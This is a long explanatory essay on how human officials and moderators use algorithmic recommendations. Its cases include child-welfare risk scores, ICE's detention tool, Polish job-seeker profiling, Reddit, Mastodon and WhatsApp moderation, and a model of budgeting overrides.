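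In the invented example, a higher upper threshold would give reviewers more to decide. Meta's change may not have had this effect, because a doubtful post that nobody reports may never reach a reviewer. Posts with less severe violations now stayed up by default, and user reports partly determined which ones were reviewed. Kaplan gave no figures for the thresholds. Because Meta also changed its rules on the same day, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of any later fall in removals came from the new rules and how much from the new thresholds.

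In government, the law may partly determine who reviews a case. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large county in the western United States where callers report suspected child abuse to a hotline. State law lists what makes a report eligible for a screening team, such as a child under six in the home. A hotline supervisor decides the rest, roughly a quarter of all calls, after consulting a colleague. The county could not halve the teams' work by changing a number, as the platform's manager could. Volunteer moderators can often reduce their work this way because they set some of their own filters.

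### What the person sees

Screens make some facts easier to consult than others. Mihalache and Szostak describe reviewers who have to open several windows to check a policy or a user's history, and argue that every unnecessary click and second of loading time adds to fatigue. They recommend a single interface that shows context, such as the user's recent violations, and highlights the most relevant part of a long policy.

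Software that picks out the relevant rules and history would save time, and a reviewer with 30 seconds might finally be able to look at the context. But it would also steer her. If it highlights the section on threats, she is less likely to look for the exception for news reporting further down. If it shows her the poster's three earlier violations, she may read an ambiguous joke less charitably. Whoever decides what the software treats as relevant gains some of the discretion that the reviewer loses.

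The way a risk score is presented can affect how child-welfare staff screen reports about families, because they can take in a colour before they read the number. In Allegheny County, for example, the score appears with a red, yellow and green thermometer, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022).

Douglas County, Colorado, showed caseworkers a child's risk score from 1 to 20 on a dial, beside a chart of how many children with each score were later removed from their homes. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers discussed only the score, not the chart. According to the chart, a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years. A child with the maximum score of 20, which sounds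 close to certain, had a 35% chance.

Designers can also choose when a score appears. Douglas County told its teams to discuss a report and reach a view before opening the score. Allegheny County hides the score from the investigators who visit a family after the screening decision, as its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). An investigator who knew that a family had a high score, such as 19, might be more likely to interpret an untidy kitchen as a sign of neglect.

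### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

American immigration officers have used a risk score to decide whether to detain people while their deportation cases are pending. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced the Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 and launched it nationally in early 2013. The tool rated each person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public as low, medium or high. Based on these ratings, it either recommended release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release) or detention without bond, or referred the case to a supervisor without a recommendation.

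Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the tool's scoring rules and data on nearly 455,000 custody decisions. They found that ICE had removed two of the tool's four outputs. The tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, under President Obama, and release in June 2017, under President Trump. After that, it could only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor. According to Defense One (2018), the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said the 2017 change was meant to align the tool with an executive order on border security.

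ICE had also changed how the tool calculated risk. From February 2015, it added 14 points to the flight-risk score of anyone who had entered the country without authorisation after January 2014, and 9 points counted as high. Living with close family, having a settled address, having a citizen spouse or child, military service and owning property each took off one point, so someone with all five would still have had 9 points and a high rating. An officer who saw only the word "high" would not have known that the rating was due to the person's date of entry.

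*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measured the effect of the 2017 change by comparing decisions shortly before and after 5 June. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The tool now referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. The people ICE arrested are unlikely to have become much more dangerous overnight, so the new software is the most plausible explanation for the drop in releases.

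The change also made release more work, although officers' formal discretion stayed the same. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that an officer had to record whether he agreed with the recommendation and give reasons if he did not, and that a supervisor then made the final decision. Before June 2017, an officer who wanted to release a low-risk woman could usually agree with the tool. Afterwards, he had to explain in writing why he disagreed, and his supervisor could reject his explanation. Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule such officers.

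Yet before the change, these officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them. When the tool gave no recommendation, supervisors mostly chose detention too. More than half of the detained people in a national sample were in fast-track deportation proceedings, and the tool recommended detention without bond for them because of that status. Officers who agreed with it in those cases were not necessarily trusting its risk ratings.

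Override rates at ICE are difficult to interpret, because a fall doesn't necessarily mean that officers trust the risk assessment tool more. Officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year, and 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. Koulish and Evans found that ICE judged the tool by how often officers overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to make it recommend whatever supervisors preferred. In February 2017, officers began overriding the tool to detain low-risk people. In June, ICE built this practice into a new version, and the disagreement rate fell sharply.

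The tool and the officers influenced each other. Officers who already favoured detention got recommendations that matched their view, and the minority who had been releasing people lost the recommendation that supported their decisions. A manager who saw only the lower override rate might conclude that the software had improved.

### Polish clerks and their three profiles

In Poland, clerks in public employment offices used a profiling tool from 2014 until the government abolished it in 2019. They asked each unemployed person a set of questions, and a computer used the answers to assign one of three profiles. The profile determined what kinds of help the office could offer, and people with the third profile could get very little.

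The profile was officially advice, and clerks could change it. They did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Niklas and his colleagues attributed this to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the computer was objective.

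A clerk who never changes a profile may still be using her judgment, because she also records the answers and can influence the result before the computer calculates it. If a man hesitates when she asks how far he would travel for work, she can help him settle on the answer that leads to a better profile. Official override statistics would count her as fully compliant. The homelessness staff in Los Angeles had the same kind of hidden discretion when they filled in survey answers.

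The system ended over a different legal problem. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute had to set out the types of data the offices collected for profiling. The government had set them out in a ministerial regulation.

### Automation bias, and an accidental test of it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary information. A worker may act on a wrong recommendation, for example by investigating a family that software has wrongly flagged (an error of commission). She may also overlook a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when its advice is useful.

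The Polish figure does not prove automation bias, because clerks who checked every profile and found it reasonable might also have changed few. A proper test needs cases in which the output is wrong and the worker could notice. Allegheny County created such cases by accident when it gave its staff false scores about children, which an agency could hardly do on purpose.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the county's tool from its launch in August 2016 to December 2017. A technical fault had caused some database queries to return zero, so a parent with a record might appear to have none. Most of the scores on the screen were close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared both sets of scores with what the workers had done.

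The tool had changed workers' decisions. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it adopted the tool, but afterwards it investigated more reports with high scores and fewer with low or moderate scores. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report if the predicted risk of a child's removal was 18 or more out of 20. Among reports whose correct score was that high, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

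Even so, workers often disagreed with the tool. They investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked as needing approval to dismiss, and 57% of those marked only because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

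The workers did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which were correct. A worker who read that a father had recently lost custody of another child could take this into account without knowing that the software had missed it.

These results count against strong automation bias, although 57% of the wrongly flagged families were still investigated. "Wrongly" means only that the software had miscalculated its own prediction. Some of those children may well have been in danger, and some with correctly calculated high scores may have been safe, so the results don't show how far such overrides help the children involved.

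### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A different danger is selective adherence, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. If a benefits officer accepts a fraud warning about an immigrant but double-checks the same warning about a native-born claimant, the office discriminates even if the software treats the two alike.

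Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it. They were not more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments. Defining automation bias as a stronger inclination to follow the algorithm is demanding, because people who trusted both sources too much would not show it.

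The second experiment, with 904 participants, did find selective adherence, as participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had reached its height shortly before, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the bias depends partly on recent news and might return once the scandal fades.

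De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for something similar in Allegheny County. Among reports whose correct score fell in the highest group, the investigation rate rose for both Black and white children after the county introduced the tool, slightly more for white children. It did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. These results are reassuring, but they compare averages, so a worker could still have treated individual families differently.

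### Caseworkers who argued with the score

Most studies infer how officials use a score from their decisions, but Eiermann and colleagues could read transcripts of what officials said. Douglas County videotaped 52 meetings in which teams of caseworkers screened reports of child maltreatment, and 41 recordings survived. The transcripts cover 207 reports, some of which the county had randomly assigned to teams that could see the risk score. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the recordings are much older. The county's trial of the scoring tool began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

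Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history, read the new allegation, discussed what to do and only then opened the score. If the score matched the team's view, members said it made sense and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score.

Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless. Caseworkers had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score did not favour either choice. Yet the reports with these scores were often the ones they most wanted help with. After a long and difficult discussion of one family, a team opened the score and found an 8, which did not help them decide.

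When a score contradicted their judgement, caseworkers looked for a fault in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or could not account for a recent divorce. Some of these objections were sound. The tool used historical records, not the new allegation, so its score could not reflect that a mother had just injured her child. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

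But some of their reasoning was wrong. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. They sometimes guessed a score before opening it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) mentions research in which Allegheny's workers, who had received little information about their tool, also made a game of working out how it worked.

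A high score changed a decision only twice. In one instance, a team had decided not to investigate possible physical abuse, but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team was going to dismiss an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed combining the allegation with it.

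Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant relationship between scores and decisions, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a ten-point higher score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half, or raising them by about 80%. The transcripts are more convincing than the statistics. They show people defending a decision they had already made. This has the same weakness as selective adherence, because only unwelcome advice gets checked. It is not quite the same behaviour, because the teams sorted scores by whether they agreed with them and the study did not test for stereotypes.

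The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and may have discussed reports more thoroughly than usual. The tool was also new. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a similar score over a longer period, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. For technical reasons, teams in their county could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. When teams could see the score, they investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive form of investigation. The score had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and its effects faded over time.

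### Why some workers defer and others do not

ICE officers had to give reasons whenever they disagreed with a recommendation, yet they rejected most recommendations to release and hardly any to detain, so the effort of overriding cannot fully explain their choices. They probably expected a supervisor to accept an override more readily if it led to detention than if it led to release. Hausman suggests that their lack of independence may explain why they so rarely overrode a recommendation to detain. In one study he cites, American judges, who do not answer to a supervisor in this way, overrode more than half of such recommendations.

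Allegheny's workers also needed approval to dismiss the highest-scoring reports, and still dismissed a third of them. Unlike many workers, they had a separate source of information that they knew how to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that these workers could open the original records and had learned to make decisions before the tool was introduced. They also suggest that the tool's lack of explanation may have helped. A neat summary of the records might have persuaded workers that they did not need to read them.

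In Douglas County, the order of events probably also mattered. The team saw the score only after agreeing on a decision aloud, so changing the decision meant reopening the discussion. If they had seen the score first, it might have shaped how they read the allegation. Showing it afterwards protected their independence but made the score easy to dismiss. An agency that wants its staff to use a score and think for themselves may have to accept that they will sometimes be swayed by it and sometimes dismiss it.

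For *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow interviewed officials and found that they most often combined a tool's output with their own judgment, sometimes ignored it and rarely deferred to it. Their use of a tool depended on their view of human judgment and on whether they understood the tool, saw value in it, could suggest changes to it and found that it matched their expectations. However, officials may not notice or admit their own deference, so interviews could make it look rarer than it is.

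Platform reviewers seem more likely than child-welfare caseworkers to defer to software, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies observed platform reviewers. A reviewer with 30 seconds, no colleague to consult and a label already on the screen has few of the advantages that helped caseworkers disagree with the software. An auditor who sees the same label may well agree with it too, in which case deferring also protects the reviewer's quality score.

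Staff may follow these tools more closely as the tools get older. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer workers at a child-abuse hotline followed risk scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The newer workers may have lacked confidence for other reasons, but staff turnover is high, so most of an agency's staff will soon never have worked without a score. The US government is now funding further trials of such tools, according to Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). An evaluation in a tool's first year will mostly observe people who learned the job without it, so it may overestimate how many wrong scores later staff will catch.

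## Volunteer moderators who set their own rules and tools

Volunteer moderators often choose the software they use, unlike the caseworkers and immigration officers who accepted or rejected risk scores. On Reddit, whoever starts a community (a subreddit) governs it together with the moderators they appoint, as Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*. These volunteers write the community's rules, configure software to enforce them and decide individual cases, whereas paid reviewers only decide cases and have to meet their employer's targets.

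However, Reddit owns the site, controls the underlying tools, has its own rules and can remove moderators it is unhappy with. Moderators have wider formal discretion than reviewers, but much of it depends on terms that Reddit can change.

Reddit reported that volunteer moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in one reporting period, and that automated tools handled 68.6% of those removals. That leaves about 25 million that people removed by hand.

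### How AutoModerator works

AutoModerator, Reddit's best-known tool for moderators, checks each new post against conditions that the community's moderators write, such as a banned phrase or the age of the author's account. When a post meets a condition, AutoModerator takes the action the moderators specified, such as removing the post or holding it until a moderator has looked at it.

Suppose the moderators of a houseplant community are tired of advertisements from new accounts. They set AutoModerator to hold any post from an account less than seven days old. That evening a woman joins Reddit to ask whether the lily her cat has just chewed is poisonous. AutoModerator holds her question, so other members cannot see it. A moderator later realises that the question is genuine and approves it, but this may not happen until the next morning.

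AutoModerator applied the moderators' rule as written. The rule's condition was a rough guide to who was advertising, and it caught someone who wasn't advertising. The moderators could cut the account-age limit to one day, which would let more advertisements through, or exempt posts that contain the word "poisonous". Reddit recommends its own Reputation Filter as a "more nuanced" substitute for account-age limits, but moderators who switch to it have to rely on Reddit's assessment of who is reputable.

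Jhaver and colleagues studied AutoModerator in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), when automated moderation on Reddit mostly meant matching words and patterns. Moderators sometimes adapted their rules to the program. Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Group Rules with AI*, mention communities that required captions on images to help AutoModerator work. Communities also kept a page recording who had changed each setting, so that moderators could hold one another to account. By contrast, few of the caseworkers in earlier examples could have found out who set the threshold on their screen.

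### Working through the queue

A post that AutoModerator has held goes to the moderation queue, or modqueue, along with posts and comments that users have reported. The queue is the only place where moderators can systematically check what the filters have caught. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators, who together ran 408 communities, about how they use the queue. Forty-three spent one to five hours a week on moderation, and 14 spent more than 20.

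The researchers found people who had posted in five forums about moderation, listed the communities those people ran, and wrote to 1,400 communities in April 2025. They stopped early because another team had just caused an uproar by studying a Reddit community without its consent. Most of the important questions were open-ended, and the first author sorted the answers into themes.

No manager tells these volunteer moderators where to begin in the moderation queue. A little over half of those who used the queue worked through it in order at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items because those discussions were still going on, and others with the oldest because they thought that was fairer.

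Moderators also disagreed about whether to begin with users' reports or with posts that filters had held. One advised newcomers that "humans are always a priority over machines", but personally began with the held posts because a new user might need urgent help. Others cleared the obvious cases first, then turned to those that might escalate. The moderator whose advice gave the study its title treated reports like smoke alarms and looked for clusters that might indicate a bigger fire.

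The queue is poorly suited to some of this work. An item disappears as soon as a moderator acts on it, which is inconvenient if she wants to delete a comment, lock the discussion and ban the author. One moderator wanted to see reports from people before those from AutoModerator, but could not sort the queue that way. Nearly three-quarters of the moderators had found themselves handling the same report as a colleague. Reddit shows when other moderators are active, but this works reliably only if the whole team uses the newer version of the site, and many experienced moderators prefer the old one.

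More than 84% of the volunteers at least sometimes left the queue to find out more about a case. They read the rest of the conversation, looked up the author's history or asked a colleague. A moderator of a book community searched the web to check whether a cover belonged to a real book. Reviewers with 30 seconds per post can seldom do this. The volunteers were free to take their time, though some also had a backlog.

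Four respondents did not use the queue. One of them helped run two communities with millions of members each and left most of the work to AutoModerator and custom AI systems. This respondent thought moderators should spend their time on "community building". If nobody else on the team checks the queue, a question that the software wrongly holds in one of those communities may never reach a person.

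The respondents came from 100 of the communities the researchers contacted, about one in fourteen, and they reported their own habits. People who post in forums about moderation are probably keener than most moderators. The survey is good evidence that moderators' methods vary, but its percentages may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

### The spread of formal rules

Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) found in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* that many subreddits moved towards longer and more formal sets of rules over the years, even though they had much freedom to set their own. They collected 10,183 archived copies of rule pages from 2,281 subreddits, dating from January 2011 to July 2023. A language model sorted the rules into 12 categories, such as harassment, spam and formatting. A statistical method then grouped the subreddits into seven types, from "Minimalist" to "Strict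 Regulation", based on which categories their rules covered.

Between 2011 and 2013, 37–51% of the communities that entered the archive each year were Minimalist. Later communities increasingly started with rules about civility, or about the topic and format of posts. Existing communities also moved between lighter and heavier types from one month to the next, with 1,160 moves towards heavier regulation and 796 towards lighter.

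Van Koevering and colleagues call this drift "irreversible", which seems too strong because about 41% of the moves went the other way. Some of the moves may not have happened. The model's labels matched the majority view of three human coders for only 67% of rules, so a small change of wording could have made a community appear to switch type. The archive also has gaps. These problems less easily explain the change in how new communities start, because that change was large and lasted for years.

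A community's size was the most consistent predictor of whether it would adopt a rule. Communities also tended to adopt rules that others on similar topics already had, and some rules, such as bans on off-topic posts, spread between communities that shared a moderator. There was no sign that communities copied the biggest subreddits. Kiene and colleagues interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and independent social-media servers, and found that they adopted rules to solve problems, but also partly to make their community look legitimate or to distinguish it from its neighbours.

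More rules do not necessarily mean less discretion. One formal rule in the Reddit data, "Bans are enforced at moderators discretion", leaves the decision to the moderators. Communities also revised their rules about enforcement more often than any others. Moderators with many rules can choose which to invoke, as Lipsky's welfare workers did.

### Mastodon, where communities run their own servers

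Reddit's communities might have become more formal because the company pushed them. Comparing them with Mastodon partly tests this explanation, because no company runs the whole network. Mastodon is a social network of independent servers, and each server's administrators decide who may join and what they may post. They can also block other servers, which stops the two servers' users from interacting.

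*Federating Governance* (Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong, 2026) collected 28,910 rules in August 2024 from 6,660 Mastodon servers, which had from one to more than two million users. Rules against hate speech, harassment and illegal content were common on servers of every size, but larger servers' rules covered more subjects. On average, a server with ten times as many users had 34% more rules, and its rules contained 53% more words in total.

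Longer rules were also harder to read. A standard readability score, which runs from 0 to 100, fell by about eight points with each tenfold increase in users. This is awkward because large servers have more newcomers who need to understand the rules. Contact with other servers mattered much less, as a tenfold increase in connections was associated with only 9% more rules.

The similarity to Reddit suggests that size itself encourages formal rules, whoever owns the platform. But the study compared different servers at one time and did not follow them as they grew. Servers with thorough rules may attract more users, or ambitious founders may write long rules on the first day. The researchers could recover older rules for only 60 servers, and only 11 of those changed their rules between October 2022 and January 2023, when many people were arriving from Twitter.

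A Mastodon administrator has more control than a subreddit's moderators because no company can dismiss her from her own server. She still has to obey the law, and other administrators can cut her users off from their own servers if they dislike her rules. That may explain some of the agreement about hate speech.

### What WhatsApp administrators would hand over to AI

WhatsApp groups are usually smaller and more personal. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them, and leaves moderation largely to each group's administrators. Nayak and colleagues interviewed 20 administrators in India, for about an hour each, to find out which moderation tasks they would give to software. The administrators' groups ranged from families and friends to university classes and a housing society with 400 members.

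In the first part of the session, administrators asked Meta's chatbot to write rules for their groups. Several were glad of the help. The administrator of a support group for people with albinism, which affects eyesight, was impressed by a suggested rule that audio messages should be short and clear, because members used them a lot. But the chatbot produced generic lists of 12 to 15 rules, and administrators cut or rewrote many of them. The administrator of a family group deleted a rule telling relatives to support each other "through thick and thin". Another expected his friends to mock him if he posted any written rules.

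In the second part, the researchers showed mock-ups of a chatbot that could read messages, report violations and warn offenders. Administrators of large groups were fairly willing to let it summarise problems, spot trends and propose new rules, but they wanted to approve the rules themselves. Some would have consulted other administrators or the members first. Many thought they had no right to let software read the group's messages without members' consent.

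Administrators' views on warnings depended on who would receive them. Those who ran small groups mostly wanted to write to friends themselves. In a large group of computer science students, a woman who dealt with men posting adult jokes preferred the AI to warn the men she did not know, because they might harass her if she did it. A few people in close-knit groups also liked the idea of a chatbot playing the "bad cop" with an elderly relative. Administrators kept decisions that required them to know the person or understand a joke, and some were happy to give up the unpleasant job of delivering the result, so they did not divide the tasks simply by difficulty.

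Nobody used the enforcement tools in a real group, so these are predictions. An administrator who now insists on approving every rule might stop reading the suggestions after a month.

### What Reddit still controls

No court or ministry has to approve a houseplant community's seven-day limit, but light regulation from outside does not necessarily give moderators wide discretion. It also leaves the platform free to restrict them, and Reddit has done so in several ways.

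Reddit lets communities make their own rules only "on top of ours". In June 2020, it updated its policy on hate speech and banned r/The_Donald, a large community of Donald Trump's supporters (Vanian, 2020). The community's moderators could not have kept it open by voting for different rules. Van Koevering and colleagues found that around that time communities became less likely to copy one another's rules on hate speech and harassment, but more likely to adopt broad sets of rules about civility. They suggest that communities had less need for rules that Reddit was now enforcing itself, and turned to matters they could still decide.

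Reddit also controls access to its data. Many moderators use bots and add-ons that other people wrote, which retrieve posts and carry out actions through an interface called an API. In 2023 Reddit introduced API prices that led popular apps such as Apollo to close. Moderators across the site used their powers to close their communities to visitors in protest.

The protest showed that moderators could still change the subject of their community, but could not keep it closed and expect to stay in charge. A Reddit employee told the moderators of r/DIY that the "expectation here is that communities reopen", according to The Verge's *Reddit blackout protest pressure mods change rules*. They reopened it, explaining that moderators appointed by Reddit might not care about the community as they did. Peters reported that the Firefox community also reopened after a message that its moderators would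 be replaced, but for a while it was about an animal species instead of the web browser.

Since then, Reddit has limited each person to moderating five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors each, with the limit due to apply from late March 2026. Reddit said that "distinct communities require distinct leaders". *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* (Harding, 2025) quotes Reddit's figure that the limit affected only about 0.1% of active moderators. One moderator saw it as punishment for the protests, according to Evotek's *Reddit Forces Mod Exits, Sparking Concerns Over Site Integrity and Misinformation*, while others welcomed it as a check on "power mods". The limit may also slow the spread of similar rules between communities that share moderators, but probably only slightly, because it affects so few people.

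The next change will affect far more communities. Reddit plans to cut off unregistered apps from 12 January and end public API access in March 2027. It says it wants to stop scraping and automated abuse. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). Reddit expects their developers to rebuild them on its own Developer Platform and is offering $1 million in funding to help. If a bot's developer has lost interest, the community that depends on it may lose a tool it has used for years. In the modqueue survey, 28 of the 110 moderators used outside extensions or custom bots.

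Reddit is also building Rules Hub to replace the parts of AutoModerator that enforce rules. It uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule, much as other platforms put their policies in a prompt. Horne (2026) explains in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that moderators still write the rules and choose whether the tool flags, holds or removes a post. They can try a rule on old posts first and read a log of the tool's reasons. Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities.

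This could be an improvement for the houseplant community. Its moderators could write "no advertising" and rely on the model to distinguish a question about a sick cat from an advertisement. But moderators who wrote the seven-day condition know exactly how AutoModerator will treat a six-day-old account. With the newer tool, Reddit chooses the model that interprets "advertising" and can replace it. Reddit also decides which rules the tool supports. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, reports that Reddit expanded this range in September and said some disabled rules might now be enabled, after it had contacted the communities concerned. Scott's newsletter in *Reddit mods* relays a complaint that Rules Hub enforced only two of eight rules. Moderators can write all eight, but would have to enforce the other six another way.

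According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement methods until moderators have helped test the replacements. Reddit made this promise voluntarily, and moderators can do little to enforce it except protest again.

### Arbitrary treatment of users

Users may not share the moderators' wish for more freedom. One of the WhatsApp administrators ran a group that bought beauty products together. After someone she had added with a foreign number posted a suspicious message with a link, she banned all non-Indian numbers, and she did not have to justify the rule to anyone. The rule was quick and probably reassured her members, but it also shut out every Indian customer with a foreign number.

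Reddit users can be treated just as unevenly. In the modqueue survey, one moderator who was unsure whether a comment was a joke would check whether its author had a history of trolling in other communities. Another refused to "punish a person for behavior outside of the sub". The first could therefore ban a user for an ambiguous comment that the second would leave unpunished. Alipour and colleagues found that moderators disputed about one case in seven, which suggests that this can also happen within a single team.

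Users who dislike a community can leave and start their own. This works better for a dozen people who want a more serious orchid forum than for someone banned from the main community for her city or illness, because the people she wants to talk to will still be there. Members also cannot vote their moderators out. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that the company might allow this, but an employee then said the company had no plans for such a tool and that only Reddit's staff could remove a community's top moderator, according to The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears about rules*.

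Reddit's control over moderators can protect users as well as the company. Reddit has a code of conduct for moderators, and it acted on 878 reports under the code in the same period that moderators removed 81 million items. Those reports concern moderators' behaviour more than individual removals, so a user who thinks a decision was unfair will usually have to raise it with the moderators who made it.

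Better explanations would help without taking decisions away from moderators. In October 2026, Reddit began testing automatic notices for authors whose posts a moderator had removed by hand without giving a reason. The notice links to the post but does not explain the removal, so the author still has to ask the moderators why.

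## When people override a recommendation and whether it helps

Override rates, such as those of the Polish clerks and the American immigration officers, do not show how many decisions were right. To judge an override, a manager would have to compare its outcome with what would have happened if the official had followed the recommendation, which the manager cannot observe.

Overrides take time, may annoy a supervisor, and sometimes use up a place in a programme that somebody else needed. A worker who can make only a few therefore has to decide whether a case deserves one, even when she is sure the recommendation is wrong.

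### Saving an override for a better case

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model this choice mathematically. A caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period two households arrive, and she has one place to give, for example in a housing programme. The default gives it to the household in greater need. She can use an override to give it to the other household, which makes sense if that household would benefit more.

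The neediest household may not be the one that would benefit most from a housing place. Agencies often tell caseworkers to put the most vulnerable household first, but judge them by how many households stay housed. If a place would improve the needier family's welfare by 3 points and the other family's by 5, overriding the recommendation gains 2 points. If the needier family would also benefit more, overriding gains nothing. In the basic model, either family is equally likely to benefit more, so overriding offers a gain in half of all periods.

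The caseworker can see the gain on offer now, but not the ones that will come later. Let V(t, k) be the extra benefit she can expect from holding k overrides with t periods left, including the present one. Let p be the chance that a period offers no gain, and G the size of the gain when there is one. Then:

V(t, k) = p × V(t − 1, k) + (1 − p) × average of max[ V(t − 1, k), G + V(t − 1, k − 1) ]

The term with p covers a period without a gain, in which she keeps all her overrides. In a period with a gain, she either saves the override or collects G and continues with one fewer override, whichever is better. The average is over all possible sizes of G. V is zero when she has no periods or no overrides left.

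It follows that she should override only if G is at least as large as this threshold:

threshold(t, k) = V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

The threshold is what the override would be worth to her if she kept it.

Suppose she has one override to use over three periods, and each period has a one-half chance of offering a gain. Gain sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small gains are common and large ones are rare. The easiest way to find her best strategy is to start with the last period and work backwards.

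In the last period she has no reason to save the override, so her threshold is 0 and she overrides whenever there is any gain, which happens half the time. An override she still holds at that point is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average.

With two periods left, she should use the override only for a gain of at least 0.5. An exponential gain with a mean of 1 exceeds 0.5 with probability e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so her chance of overriding is 0.5 × 0.61, or about 30%. Such gains, when they exceed a threshold, do so by 1 on average, whatever the threshold is, so the additional period adds about 0.30 × 1 to the 0.50 she could expect by waiting. The override is therefore worth about 0.80 with two periods left, and this is her threshold with three left. Her chance of seeing a gain that large is 0.5 × e^(−0.80), or about 22%.

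| Periods left | Threshold | Threshold if all gains are 1,000 times larger | Chance of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 803 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 500 | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

These chances apply only if she has not yet used the override. She sometimes waits for a larger gain and ends up with none. There is a 27% chance that she never uses the override, but only a 12.5% chance that no gain appears in any of the three periods. On average, she still gains about 1.03 by following the thresholds, compared with 0.875 if she used the override on the first gain of any size.

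Such a worker's override rate would climb from 22% to 50% only because she had less reason to save overrides for later. A supervisor who saw the increase might wrongly suspect that she was trusting the default less.

### Why larger gains do not mean more overrides

If gains are measured in euros instead of thousands of euros, all the numbers become 1,000 times larger. The value of waiting is an average of possible future gains, so it grows by the same factor. With two periods left, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 500, and a gain of 0.6, now recorded as 600, still exceeds it. The caseworker overrides in the same cases as before, and the chances are still 22%, 30% and 50%.

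The formula for V shows that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. Multiplying G and every V on the right-hand side by 1,000 also multiplies both options inside the brackets by 1,000, so the larger option stays larger and V on the left-hand side grows by the same factor. V is zero when no periods remain, so the argument works for one period, then for two, and so on. Adding a fixed amount to every household's improvement makes no difference either, because the gain is the difference between two households' improvements.

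The model predicts that two offices with equal budgets of overrides will override equally often, even if one hands out bus passes and the other hands out beds in a cold winter, where every gain is 1,000 times larger. Larger gains increase the value of using an override now, but they increase the value of saving it for later by the same factor.

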